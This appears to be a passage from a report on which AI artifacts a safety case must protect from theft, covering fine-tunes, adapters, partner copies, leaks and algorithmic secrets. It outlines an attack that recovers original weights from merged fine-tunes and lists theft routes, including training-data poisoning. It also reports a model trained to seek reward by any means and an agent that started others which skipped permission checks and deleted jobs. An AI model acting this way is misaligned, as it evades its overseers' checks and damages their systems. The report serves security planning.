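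A developer can find out whether a collection qualifies by running the attack itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar test of the company's defences, in which Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its products, with and without measures that paraphrase the model's reasoning. Paraphrasing clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. For stored logs, the developer would train the best public model on the versions it keeps, add the RL that B allows, and test the result on the dangerous task. Running this with 10,000, 100,000 and a million transcripts would show roughly how large a collection must be to belong on the list. The 10,000 in Anthropic's criteria is a reasonable place to start, but a smaller set of full reasoning about the dangerous subject might be enough.

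Stolen logs would help a thief copy the model. Deleting logs early would reduce this risk, but developers need them to detect misuse. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

Stronger defences against distillation may also make stealing weights comparatively more attractive, because they make the ability harder to get in other ways. According to the same commentary, the August report includes these defences among the measures that have this effect. A developer that strengthens them should therefore expect more attempts to steal its stored files.

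## Customer fine-tunes and copies held by partners

When customers fine-tune a closed model, they create new versions of it, which are usually stored on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Some partners hold complete copies of the original model because they sell access to it or run it on a private network. A safety case has to cover all these files, including those on machines the developer doesn't control.

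### Merged copies and adapters

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as the most widely adopted of the methods that fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W in the original model, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + sBA

where B and A are two much thinner tables that the software learns from the customer's data, and s is a fixed number that sets how strongly the correction applies. If W has d rows and k columns, it contains d × k numbers. B and A together contain only r × (d + k), where r, called the rank, is small.

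If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the correction has a rank of 16, W contains about 67 million numbers and the correction about 262,000, which is 256 times fewer. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, and if every table in it had these proportions, the correction would take up about 8 GB.

A company can store the result as a merged copy or as an adapter. To make a merged copy, it adds the correction to the original weights once and saves the sum, which is as large as the original. An adapter is a separate file containing B and A, which the serving software applies while the shared original runs. Merging keeps the software simple, but adapters take much less space when there are many customers. By the same arithmetic, a thousand customers would need 2,000 TB of merged copies but only about 8 TB of adapters.

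A thief who takes a merged copy can run it without any other file from the developer. The customer's training may have made the model worse at some tasks, but such training usually changes the weights only slightly, and the thief can train the model further. A merged copy therefore belongs on the list of protected files whenever the original does, unless tests show that the dangerous ability is gone and that a thief could not afford to restore it.

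An adapter contains none of the original model's weights, so it is almost useless without them. A thief who already has those weights gains little from most adapters, because making a new one takes little compute. According to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), LoRA combined with 4-bit quantization lets people fine-tune models with more than 70 billion parameters on consumer hardware.

Some adapters need more care:

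- The customer may have trained the model on specialist data that a thief could not get elsewhere. If a drug company's adapter raises a model from just below the dangerous threshold T to just above it, the adapter and the model together belong on the list even though neither does alone.
- The original may already be public. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, for example. A thief would then need only the adapter.
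- The adapter may reveal something about the customer. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) showed this for image generators, using the adapter's weights to work out how many images the customer had trained on. This is a confidentiality problem and has little bearing on whether a thief can reach T.

### Recovering the original from several fine-tunes

A developer might argue that a merged copy is safer than the original because fine-tuning removed a dangerous ability. That argument is weaker if a thief can take several merged copies. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to use them to reconstruct the weights that all the copies started from. The method relies on each copy being the same original plus a different low-rank correction:

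1. Average the merged copies to get a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract the guess from each copy. The difference is an estimate of that copy's correction.
3. Simplify each difference to the closest table of rank r, because a LoRA correction cannot be more complicated than that.
4. Subtract the simplified corrections from the copies and average the results to get a better guess.
5. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

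The attacker does not need to run the model or have the adapters or any training data, and can work out an unknown rank by comparing pairs of copies. Horwitz and colleagues tested this way of finding ranks on hundreds of combinations of image-model fine-tunes and got the right ranks every time. They could also spot a copy that came from a different original, because its difference from the others was not low-rank.

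They tested the method on an image classifier (ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a language model (Mistral-7B). The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true weights, averaged over the model's layers. A score of −16 means a typical error of about 0.00000001 per weight.

| Model and kind of fine-tuning | Merged copies used | Error of a single copy | Error after recovery |
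|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, various image tasks | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, personal styles and subjects | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, example answers | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, human preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. The recovered Stable Diffusion model produced nearly the same images as the original, even though the fine-tunes came from a public marketplace and the researchers had no control over how people had made them. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics chips. When the Mistral copies had been fine-tuned with preference training, the recovered model gave the original's answers only if the attack used all eight copies.

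The largest of these models had about seven billion parameters, but the method treats each layer separately, so size alone should not stop it from working on a leading model. The type of fine-tuning is a more serious limit. The attack does not cover training that changes all the weights freely, because the differences between copies are then no longer low-rank. Quantizing the merged copies would probably also prevent exact recovery, because rounding errors aren't low-rank.

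Recovering the original weights from several ordinary customer fine-tunes gives a thief the model the customers started from. If that was the released model, it still has its refusals, and one merged copy would already have been nearly as useful. Recovery matters much more if the developer used LoRA to remove something. Suppose a developer used LoRA to make a model forget dangerous biology, and made eight such versions for different customers. Each version might pass a test for dangerous knowledge, but a thief with all eight could reconstruct the model that still had it. The developer should therefore test such versions as a set. A thief who also has a version's adapter needs only that version, because subtracting the adapter from the merged weights gives back the original.

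In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the recovery attack. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues proposed one in *LoREnc* (2026), for models that companies install on phones and similar devices. Their software removes the four strongest components from each table of weights and puts them in authorised users' adapters, partly as keys in protected hardware. Without these components, Stable Diffusion produced shapeless images and the language model GPT-2 repeated one word. The weights recovered by the attack also had large errors, even when it used many adapters.

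Ordinary retraining did more damage to the defence. The protected Stable Diffusion model scored 0.118 for how well its images matched their descriptions, against 0.267 for the original. One pass through 100,000 training examples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. A thief after a leading model could pay for much more training. Ahn and colleagues aim for practical resistance, not a cryptographic guarantee, so a developer should leave a file with this defence on its list of files to protect unless the defence also withstands an attack at the full attacker budget.

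### Fine-tunes stored on cloud platforms

A developer often can't tell from its own records how many fine-tunes exist or in what form. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that AWS manages and stores the custom models that customers make on Bedrock. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that Microsoft uses LoRA on its platform, where customers can fine-tune several OpenAI models. LoRA fine-tunes can be stored as merged copies or as adapters, so OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft which it keeps.

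One fine-tuning job can also leave several files in several places. Microsoft saves a checkpoint after each pass through the customer's data and keeps the latest three when the job finishes. Each checkpoint is a working version of the model that customers can copy between accounts. If a customer chooses the cheaper "global" training option, Microsoft copies the data and weights to whichever region does the training. Microsoft shuts down a custom model's deployment after 15 days without use, but the model remains until someone deletes it. If Microsoft merges the fine-tuned weights into the base model, each of these files could be a full copy of an OpenAI model.

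### Government networks and customers' own buildings

Partners also hold copies of the original model. A cloud company that offers a closed model needs the weights on its machines, and some customers want the model hosted where no outside company can see their requests.

In January 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. That August, Google made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install in their own buildings and run without an internet connection.

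Copies installed on a customer's machines can weaken a safety case even if no one steals them. The developer can install its filters there too, but on a disconnected network it can't watch for misuse or quickly repair a weakness, so it relies on the customer to do both. The customer may be very trustworthy and better guarded than the developer, which would make the arrangement reasonable, but the evidence for that has to come from the customer.

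A partner's copy may also differ from the public model. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work in classified environments, and said these models refuse less often when handling classified material. If Anthropic achieved this by changing the weights, Claude Gov is a separate file, and a thief might need slightly less work to remove its refusals.

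### What Microsoft may hold under its agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gives it broader rights than an ordinary cloud company has, and the two companies have published some of the terms. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot.

The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 was more specific. It extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, and separated them from its rights to research, which it defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The research rights were to last until 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, if that came sooner. The definition of research leaves out the following, to which Microsoft kept its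 rights:

- model architecture and model weights
- the code for running models and the code for fine-tuning them
- intellectual property related to data centre hardware and software

Microsoft's right to use weights does not prove that it has a copy of every file. But a partner with everything on this list could run a model and train it further. An attacker who broke into such a partner could take the weights and the software together, and avoid much of the engineering that a thief with only a weight file would have to do.

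The October terms also counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft had some rights to models that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI's list of files should therefore specify whether Microsoft has received any internal models, especially helpful-only ones. The terms also allowed for Microsoft to use OpenAI's intellectual property to develop its own advanced models, within limits on computing power. If Microsoft started from OpenAI's weights, it would hold a descendant of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI would have no copy of that descendant.

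OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud company. The announcement does not mention weights or research methods, so it is unclear whether the October definitions still apply. Because OpenAI can now use other clouds, more companies will probably hold its weights. A developer should update its list when it signs an agreement like this, before any files are transferred.

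### The Mistral leak

On January 28, 2024, a customer's copy of a model from the French company Mistral became public when someone using the name "miqudev" uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as miqu-1-70b. A link to it also appeared on the message board 4chan. The upload consisted of quantized files for a 70-billion-parameter model. The most precise version used between five and six bits per weight and took up just under 50 GB.

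People who tried the model soon suspected that it came from Mistral. It used the same instruction format as Mistral's models, and its answers and test scores were close to those of Mistral Medium, the company's best model at the time, which Mistral offered only through its own servers.

Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the origin and said that an over-enthusiastic employee at one of the company's early-access customers had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had built that model by further training Llama 2, which Meta had published. Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

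By then, others were already building on the leaked model. They converted the most precise file back to a 16-bit format, which could not restore the detail lost in rounding but let them use standard training software. They then published fine-tuned versions and blends with other models, including one of about 120 billion parameters made by repeating layers of the original. Asking the first uploader to delete the files would not have removed any of these.

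The leak did little harm, since Mistral had shared an old model fairly freely and nobody considered it dangerous. But it matters for a safety case because a developer that considers only break-ins will underestimate the risk of weights getting out. The person responsible worked for a company that was allowed to have the file, so they did not have to break into Mistral. The report that found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025 presumably did not count this case. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source, but it did not stop the files from spreading.

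### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard includes corporate spies among the attackers it is meant to stop. By November 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude from their data centres, and a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Weights can be no more secure, the critic reasoned, than the companies that supply the computers. The argument ran as follows:

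1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at its cloud providers.
2. Copies of Claude's weights run in many of the providers' ordinary data centres.
3. A team with the support of a senior executive at a provider could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines and could alter the access records.
4. A competent team with that much access could read the weights from a running machine.

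The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought even this was too high, because executives would face prison and the company would lose its customers' trust. But the standard applies to whole categories of attackers, with no exception for those with good reasons not to attack.

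Much of the disagreement was about the word "insider". Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy on May 14, 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, to exclude every insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Until then, according to Anthropic, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

One Anthropic employee replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another said that the May change had put the critic's scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whether they work for Anthropic or a partner, which is also how the US government's cybersecurity agency uses the word.

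The critic found this reading unnatural, and noted that it would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard instead of the 50 to 100 readers would expect. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. He then narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights themselves and did not know why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights". On this view, a data centre worker who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights is still an attacker that Anthropic must stop. His impression was that Anthropic could stop such a worker, though he said he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners.

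Whether a cloud provider could steal a model it hosts is partly a technical question. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can log in to a customer's machine or read its data. An outside security firm reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. A critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them. The protections are more credible against a single dishonest technician than against a provider whose executives have approved the theft, since the provider controls the buildings, the hardware and many of the records.

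The dispute ended without agreement on whether Anthropic was meeting its standard. The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the meaning of the 2025 footnote still matters because the company's plans continue to depend on the ASL-3 standard.

For a safety case about weapons, a spying executive may be the least important threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would want Claude's weights for commercial reasons and would have strong reasons to keep them secret. Criminals are a more direct concern because they often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the standard excludes insiders with access to the weights, it is unclear whether it covers a criminal group that uses such an insider's password. Anthropic claims to stop criminal groups, so its argument depends on the standard covering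 this kind of attack.

If a provider's staff count as outsiders, the developer needs evidence that they can't extract the weights. If they count as insiders and are out of scope, the safety case must say that it relies on their honesty and on how well their employer guards their accounts. In both cases, a reviewer should ask for the provider's name, which model variants it holds and which roles can access them, because without that information the reviewer can't check a promise to protect "model weights" in every environment.

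## Whether algorithmic secrets belong on the list

OpenAI's October 2025 terms with Microsoft separated confidential research methods from model weights, and anyone writing a safety case has to decide whether to do the same. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A thief can't run a secret like a weight file, but some secrets could help them turn a stolen checkpoint, or a model anyone can download, into a dangerous one. Secrets are also harder to guard than files because staff remember them.

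### What RAND counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND published a companion to its 2024 report on weights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. They sort insights into three categories:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights** include model designs, training algorithms, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with a model's size, data and computing power.
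- **Post-training insights** improve a base model after pretraining. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- **Inference and deployment insights** make a trained model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. They include quantization methods, prompting techniques and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

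RAND's definition of an insight excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes anything already public, unless a company has built the public idea into its own private software. Since the definition covers a method for cleaning data but not the cleaned data itself, a developer that borrows it has to list sensitive datasets separately.

How easily someone could steal an insight depends on how complex it is, how many employees need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can detect it in the product. An employee can pass on a prompting trick in a sentence, while a training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight's value to a thief depends on how well it carries over to other models and how long it stays ahead of what others know. Valuable insights aren't necessarily harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind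 most modern language models, is simple enough to explain in a phone call.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that a thief might have to move 2 TB out of a company to steal a leading model's weights, but only 1 KB of text to get a useful share of the past month's algorithmic secrets. That is two billion times less data. The forecast also assumes that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are rough estimates, but even if the data sizes are off by a factor of a thousand, limits on outgoing data would do little to protect a secret.

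### How secrets get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They took 38 from the 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
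- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place

The first five depend on people remembering, saying or displaying something, and would be nearly useless for stealing a 2 TB file. Experts judged that even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could feasibly use several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

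The RAND team also proposes five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The insight levels build on the weight levels, so a company first secures its weights to a suitable standard and then adds measures for insights. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them. The first two insight levels are close to good practice at any technology company. The top two would require isolated facilities, limits on travel and perhaps government help. A company may reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. A developer that puts both on one list and promises the same protection for everything may therefore commit itself to far more disruption than it intended.

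The ratings come from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more took part in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Most of the 20 worked in security. Only one listed expertise in AI research, and one in AI safety. Their judgements are therefore better evidence of how someone might steal a technique than of what the thief could do with it. The researchers did not try to measure the damage from losing any particular insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights to protect, so the writer of a safety case still has to make that choice.

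Insiders have stolen AI secrets. RAND cites the case of a Chinese national whom the US Justice Department charged in an expanded indictment in February 2025. The indictment alleged that he uploaded proprietary technical information from Google and left to start his own company. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. This information would be useful to a company building a large data centre, but probably not to a small group that wanted to misuse a model. The case is good evidence that employees can take secrets with them, but weak evidence that losing those secrets would undermine a safety case about weapons.

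### What a thief gains from a technique

Unlike finished weights, a stolen technique does nothing until someone applies it to a model, which may take computing power, data and skilled engineers. But it can improve every later model its new owner trains, while a stolen weight file is a single model that will eventually be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a thief who learned the core of RLHF before its inventors published it. The thief could have made each of their own language models much more useful from then on.

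A thief who can't use a technique may sell it to someone who can. The attacker budget B in the inclusion test should therefore reflect the buyer's resources as well as the thief's, as it does for weights.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument for guarding techniques in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China, but that the secrets behind future models could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. He concluded that secrets needed strong protection years before weights did. Aschenbrenner was writing about competition between states, and a government with large data centres can use a training recipe in ways that a terrorist group cannot. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a safety case that has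 to withstand a state, and much less to one concerned with novices who want help with a weapon.

### How much computing power a secret is worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, secrets that put a developer t years ahead of public methods are worth

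g^t

times the computing power. The RAND report relies on a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. In that study, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Secrets worth 18 months would then be worth 3^1.5, or about 5.2 times the computing power.

Suppose that training a model that reaches the dangerous threshold T costs $200 million with public methods and about $38 million with the secrets. Under the inclusion test, the secrets matter to a thief whose budget lies between those figures, if the thief also has the data and the staff. A group with $1 million could not train the model either way.

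Several other estimates are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of between three and four times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that he had wrongly assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

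*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and estimates a sixfold yearly gain. The result depends heavily on how much ability a model gains from extra computing power, which the researchers could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, the families imply yearly gains of four, five and 20 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much higher rate by taking the model that used the least computing power to reach each level of ability. The table shows what each estimate implies for the example.

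| Estimate | Yearly gain | Value of an 18-month lead | Cost of the $200 million model with the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it | 3 times | 5.2 times | $38 million |
| 2024 study, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it | 2 to 6 times | 2.8 to 15 times | $14 million to $71 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 15 times (1 to 354) | $14 million ($0.6 million to $200 million) |
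| Epoch AI | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 32 times (2.8 to 354) | $6.3 million ($0.6 million to $71 million) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 465 times | $0.4 million |

At the highest rates, even a group with $1 million could train a dangerous model if it had the secrets. A real thief would probably gain less. Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, according to Ho, and a thief who learns a method of preparing data still has to prepare the data. The estimates also count progress that developers have published, which a thief does not need to steal.

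The gain may also depend on how much computing power the thief has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, whereas the 2024 study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. They also found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with computing power, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one.

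The researchers' extrapolation attributes most of the gains they could explain to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers published both years ago. If the same is true of today's secrets, a thief who can only do a small training run will gain much less than the headline figure. This evidence is limited too, because the researchers extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

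Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the innovations they tested gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but the actual total was 7.9 times. A thief who already uses good public methods should expect some of the same overlap when adding stolen ones.

The 18-month lead is also an assumption. By one measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months in late 2026. At a threefold yearly gain, a three-month lead in methods would be worth only about 1.3 times the computing power. That is probably too low for the most secretive developers, whose private methods may be well ahead of their products, but it suggests that 5.2 is not a cautious minimum.

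These figures leave out some of what a thief gains. A thief who learns which ideas failed can skip many of the experiments that come before a final training run. DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The estimates also leave out most of the progress in post-training, because developers have published too little about how much computing they use for it. This is a serious gap for a safety case, since post-training secrets are the ones a small group is most likely to be able to use.

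### Reasons to leave secrets out

A safety case normally covers one developer's model. If a rival steals a training recipe and builds a new model with it, that model will have its own abilities and safeguards. The first developer can't test the new model or predict who will have access to it, so the developer would find it hard to include the new model in an argument about its own deployment.

Anthropic draws a similar line in its February 2026 risk report. It discusses leaks of intellectual property under "acceleration dynamics", along with distillation and the chance that competitors learn from studying its models, and keeps this separate from the sections on what people or AI systems might do with Anthropic's own models. The company accepts that it may be helping others build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, but is unsure whether faster AI development raises or lowers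 risk overall. It still calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusion that the direct risks are low, so a developer that follows this example has to discuss its secrets somewhere.

It is also hard to prove that algorithmic secrets are protected, because access logs don't record what engineers remember. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that people take secrets with them whenever they move between AI companies, and that restricting who knows what within a company may slow research because fewer people look at each problem. A reviewer has good reason to doubt a safety case that depends on hundreds of people never discussing their work.

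Secrets also lose their value, often quickly. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, and some techniques are visible in the product. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was easy to notice and copy. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues more generally that the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls as hardware improves and knowledge spreads, so controls that raise the cost only delay others from reproducing it. If competitors will rediscover and publish a technique within three months, stealing it would give a thief an advantage for only a small part of a year-long deployment.

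### Reasons to include them

The argument about a rival's new model fits pretraining secrets much better than post-training ones, because a thief with a checkpoint does not have to build a new system. If an unpublished post-training method brings that checkpoint to T, the result is a modified version of the developer's own model, made dangerous by the developer's own technique. A 2024 sketch of a safety case for AI scheming lists the theft of key insights as something that could defeat its argument.

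A small team could also start from a public model, downloaded for free, and might greatly improve it with the right fine-tuning, scaffolding or prompts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give special attention to post-training and inference insights because these are fairly cheap and simple to use. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models, which came from improvements of this kind, were as big an advance as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Post-training also probably explains most of the jump in hacking skill from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

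A thief who knew the Kimi recipe would still have to pay for the extra reinforcement learning. "Cheap" in RAND's report means cheap compared with pretraining. A prompting method or scaffolding is a clearer danger, because someone can copy it in minutes and use it on rented computers.

Dean and Aschenbrenner both treat algorithmic secrets as a major asset that needs its own protection. Their work supports the claim that secrets are easy to steal and valuable to a rival state. Neither shows that a stolen technique would let a small group cause a catastrophe, and no public experiment appears to have tested this. A developer has to look at particular techniques, because the general value of secrets doesn't settle whether they belong on the list.

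### Listing secrets that make another item easier to use

A middle position is to list a secret only if it lowers the cost of using something else on the list. Suppose a thief could bring a stolen checkpoint to T for $8 million with public methods, or for $1 million with the developer's unpublished post-training recipe. A thief with $3 million needs both the checkpoint and the recipe, so the developer lists them as a pair. The same rule covers private software that an unusually designed model needs in order to run. It excludes a recipe for pretraining the next model, because that recipe doesn't make any existing file easier to use.

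This keeps the list short and ties each secret to a file that an auditor can find. It also shows that protecting the checkpoint does the most good, because the thief in the example needs both the checkpoint and the recipe, and the checkpoint is much easier to guard. A developer that protects the checkpoint well can accept more doubt about whether the recipe has leaked.

But the rule misses secrets that work on public models. For example, an unpublished scaffold might raise the best downloadable model from just below T to just above it. The rule would leave the scaffold out because it involves no listed file, even though it is the only thing the thief lacks. Such a secret needs more protection than one that works only with a well-guarded checkpoint. The rule should therefore cover any secret that lowers the cost of reaching T from either a listed artifact or a public model.

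In the earlier example, pretraining secrets cut the cost of a dangerous model from $200 million to $38 million. If the safety case must cover a thief with $50 million, those secrets meet both conditions of the inclusion test, and the developer can't leave them out merely because they concern pretraining. It must either list them or state that its safety case does not cover models that others train from scratch. The second choice is reasonable for a case about small groups and weapons, as long as the developer discusses the wider risk separately, as Anthropic does. It is harder to defend in a case that is supposed to cover states.

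A developer can find out which private methods belong on the list by assuming that all of them have leaked. It gives a test team its best private methods and the attacker budget B, then asks the team to reach T from each checkpoint that might be in scope and from the best public models. If the team fails, no private method has to be on the list for that budget. If the team succeeds, it tries again with only public methods. If that fails, at least one private method belongs on the list, and the team can remove them one at a time to find out which.

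A developer that tests its checkpoints using only public methods may conclude that an early checkpoint is harmless when a former employee would know how to finish training it. Testing with the developer's private methods puts more checkpoints on the list of files to protect, but the safety case then no longer depends on keeping those methods secret.

The approach won't work for every technique. If a private method brings a public model to T, the developer can't lock the model away and has to rely on keeping the method secret, however weak the evidence for that secrecy. The developer should then say how many people know the method and how long it expects the method to stay ahead of published work. It shouldn't claim as much confidence in that secret as in a weight file whose copies it can count.

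## Compiling the inventory and finding the item that sets the exposure

A developer that knows which kinds of artifact can matter still has to find every copy that it or its partners hold. It can do this in five steps:

1. Trace every file forward from the training run.
2. Record each holding, meaning one artifact in one place under one custodian.
3. Apply the inclusion test to each artifact.
4. Group the holdings that a single failure would expose together.
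5. Rank the groups by how likely a theft is.

Engineers list the files before testing them so that a reviewer can check both the list and the tests. If they leave out files they think are harmless, nobody can check later whether they were right.

### Tracing files forward

Nearly every set of weights comes from running a computing job, such as post-training, quantization or copying, on an earlier set. If the developer has logged what each job read and wrote, it can trace the files from the first checkpoint onward and build a family tree of the weights.

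Working backwards from the released model misses branches that the developer abandoned, though it is quicker. Anthropic abandoned one when it trained the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi, who quotes the company's August risk report, a bug in one dataset taught the model to misbehave as well as to report its own misbehaviour. Afterwards, when given the start of a harmful answer, the model continued it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset. It must have had a saved checkpoint to restart from, and it may also have kept files from the abandoned branch. Tracing the released model's history would not uncover those files, because the model does not descend from them.

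Research also produces additional sets of weights. For one experiment, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by whatever means worked, and the resulting weights had no connection to any product.

Some artifacts won't appear in the tree, so the developer has to ask its teams about stored transcripts, collections of dangerous documents and any algorithmic secrets that pass the test. Engineers also copy files by hand, so it is worth searching the company's storage for large files that aren't in the tree.

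The developer then has to work out which files are the same artifact. Matching checksums, short codes computed from the files' contents, can confirm that two files are identical. Files with different checksums may still hold the same model, because engineers often split the same weights into different pieces to suit different machines. Product names are even less reliable, since Anthropic sells one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

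### What to record about each holding

For each holding, the developer should record the place, the custodian, the size, who can read it and when someone will delete it.

The location and the custodian can vary independently. Anthropic's documentation describes two ways to use Claude on Google's cloud, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Amazon's cloud similarly offers both a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon's own Bedrock service. An entry that reads only "Google Cloud" therefore leaves a reviewer unsure whose staff run the service and whose records to ask for.

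The location listed for each item should also be specific enough to reveal a new copy. In November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that vetted government security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. All three models may already have been on Anthropic's list, but if serving them there required new copies, each copy is a new holding.

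The size affects how long a thief needs to copy the file out and what equipment could run it.

The list of readers should include anyone who can grant themselves access, the software accounts that load the weights, and AI agents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes heavy use of Mythos Preview as an autonomous agent inside the company, though without permission to manage access controls. A developer can lose track of such agents. In an incident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Nothing suggests that these agents copied weights, but an inventory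 that listed only people would not have included them.

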